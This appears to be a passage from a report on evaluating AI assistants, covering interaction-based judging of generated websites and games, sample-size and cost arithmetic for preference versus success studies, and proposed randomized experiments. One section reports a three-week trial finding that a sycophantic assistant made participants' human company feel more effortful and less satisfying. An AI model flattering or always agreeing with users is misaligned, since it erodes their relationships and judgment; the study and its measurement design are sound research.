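Some AI responses are websites or games that a judge can try out. A game may look fine in code and on screen, but playing it can reveal faults, such as a character falling through a platform. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), Chi, Hsu and colleagues gave language-model judges a record of another model using each website or game by clicking and typing, usually in up to 30 steps.

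The judges were tested on 6,858 votes from Arena, whose visitors had spent one to ten minutes trying two websites before choosing one. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the visitors 65.6% of the time when given only the code, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the record of use. GPT-5.6 Luna's agreement did not clearly improve with the extra information.

The benefit was larger for checking whether specific features worked. Judges that could run the game identified 71.1% of broken features, compared with 63.0% for judges that only read the code. Both recognised just over 90% of working features. In another test, a model tried to repair broken games that other agents had made for Arena users, and checked its own repairs. It fixed 75.5% of the broken features within five attempts when it could try out the games, compared with 55.4% when it checked only the code. A stronger language model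 judged the repairs, so these figures depend partly on its accuracy.

When judges try a product before rating it, their ratings are closer to the ones they would give in hindsight. This works well when faults appear within minutes, but it can't show whether a shop's new website brings in customers. Judges also can't test a letter to a landlord by using it themselves. The nearest equivalent would be a simulated landlord who replies to the letter, and researchers would also have to check that the replies were realistic.

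### Following people for several weeks

Some harms build up through repeated use even when each reply looks harmless. A person might come to rely on an assistant for decisions, or find friends less satisfying than a chatbot that always agrees.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant discussed personal problems in 12 sessions of 7 to 20 turns. The researchers tracked helpfulness ratings as well as time spent with other people, satisfaction with that time, and what participants did with the advice. They conclude that sycophantic AI makes human company feel more effortful and less satisfying over time.

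Comparing the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one isolates the effect of sycophancy. Comparing it with no assistant comes closer to showing whether people would be better off without it. But the group with no assistant had nothing to do between surveys, so any difference could come partly from the other participants spending 12 sessions thinking about personal problems.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) compares such trials with field studies and long simulations. Trials can establish causes, but they typically last only weeks, under artificial conditions. Field studies can track changes across a population, but it is harder to tell whether the assistant caused them. Simulation is quick and exposes nobody to harm, but a simulator that misrepresents one conversation is unlikely to predict a friendship's decline over months.

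### How many votes and conversations a study needs

Preferences are cheaper to measure than success, partly because a comparison needs fewer of them. Suppose researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To tell a 55% share of votes from an even split, they need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25/0.05² ≈ 780 votes

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, the 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a single vote when the split is even. To tell a success rate of 55% from one of 50%, they need

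(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 + 0.2475)/0.05² ≈ 1,560 conversations per model

or 3,120 for two models. Each vote compares both models directly, but each conversation tests only one, so the calculation has to allow for chance variation in both success rates. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would roughly quadruple both requirements.

SimulatorArena gives a price for the conversations. A maths conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the profile-based simulator. At $0.50 per vote, the rate in the earlier contractor example, the costs are:

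| Method | Number needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on single responses | 780 | $390 |
| Conversations with simulated users | 3,120 | $281 |
| Conversations with people | 3,120 | $16,630 |

These totals leave out staff time and the cost of checking the results. The simulated conversations look like the best value, but running more of them doesn't correct for a simulator that is too cooperative. The two differences of five percentage points also aren't equivalent, because a model that wins 55% of votes might have a much higher success rate than its rival, or a lower one.

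### A direct test of prediction

Researchers could start with the data Dou and colleagues released from SimulatorArena, where workers could press thumbs up or down on each reply. They could check whether workers who liked the early replies about a maths problem were more likely to solve it. But the same workers rated the replies and answered the problems, and a worker who was good at maths might both like the replies and solve the problem anyway.

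Randomising the replies would remove that difficulty. At some point in each conversation, one assistant would write two replies, the user would receive one at random, and the conversation would continue normally. Later, several raters would read the conversation up to that point and choose the better reply, without knowing which one the user received or how the conversation ended. If users who received the preferred reply succeeded more often, the ratings would predict success at the response level. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% would again take about 3,120 conversations.

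The same experiment could show why ratings succeed or fail by changing one feature of the rating at a time. Some raters could judge the replies after reading the rest of the conversation, which would show how much hindsight helps. Others could judge which reply will help this user more instead of which reply is better. A separate group of users could see both replies and choose for themselves.

Testing whether assistants' average ratings predict their success rates requires more assistants. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. With 20, the interval would narrow to about 0.55 to 0.92. Researchers would randomly assign users to the assistants and have blind raters compare the assistants' replies to the same messages. Some of the assistants should be close in quality, since developers have to choose between similar assistants.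 At SimulatorArena's price for maths conversations, 1,560 conversations with each of 20 assistants would cost about $166,000.

The tasks need outcomes that someone can check. Programming tasks could use hidden tests. For the deposit dispute, participants could receive a lease, some emails and photographs of the flat, one of which shows the broken blind. The participants, rather than a script, would decide what to tell the assistant. A housing lawyer who didn't know which assistant had helped could judge the letter and the decision whether to threaten to go to court. The study should also include short, clear tasks, such as cutting a paragraph to two sentences. Ratings should predict success on these tasks, so if they didn't, the researchers would have reason to suspect a fault in the study.

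A follow-up would test whether any benefit lasted. Kirk and colleagues ran a single-session experiment alongside their month-long trial and surveyed its participants again five weeks later, after a month without AI contact. Participants in this evaluation could also return after five weeks, to write a similar letter without help. If half of them dropped out, as in Kewenig and colleagues' three-day follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit twice as many to keep the same precision. They would also have to check whether dropout rates differed between the assistants' users. A smaller group with real disputes could report months later whether they had recovered their deposits.

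The researchers should publicly name one main outcome, such as task success, before starting. If they tested five independent outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, they would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. They could also run simulated users through the same tasks, at little extra cost, to see whether the same replies and assistants lead to success with simulated users as with people.
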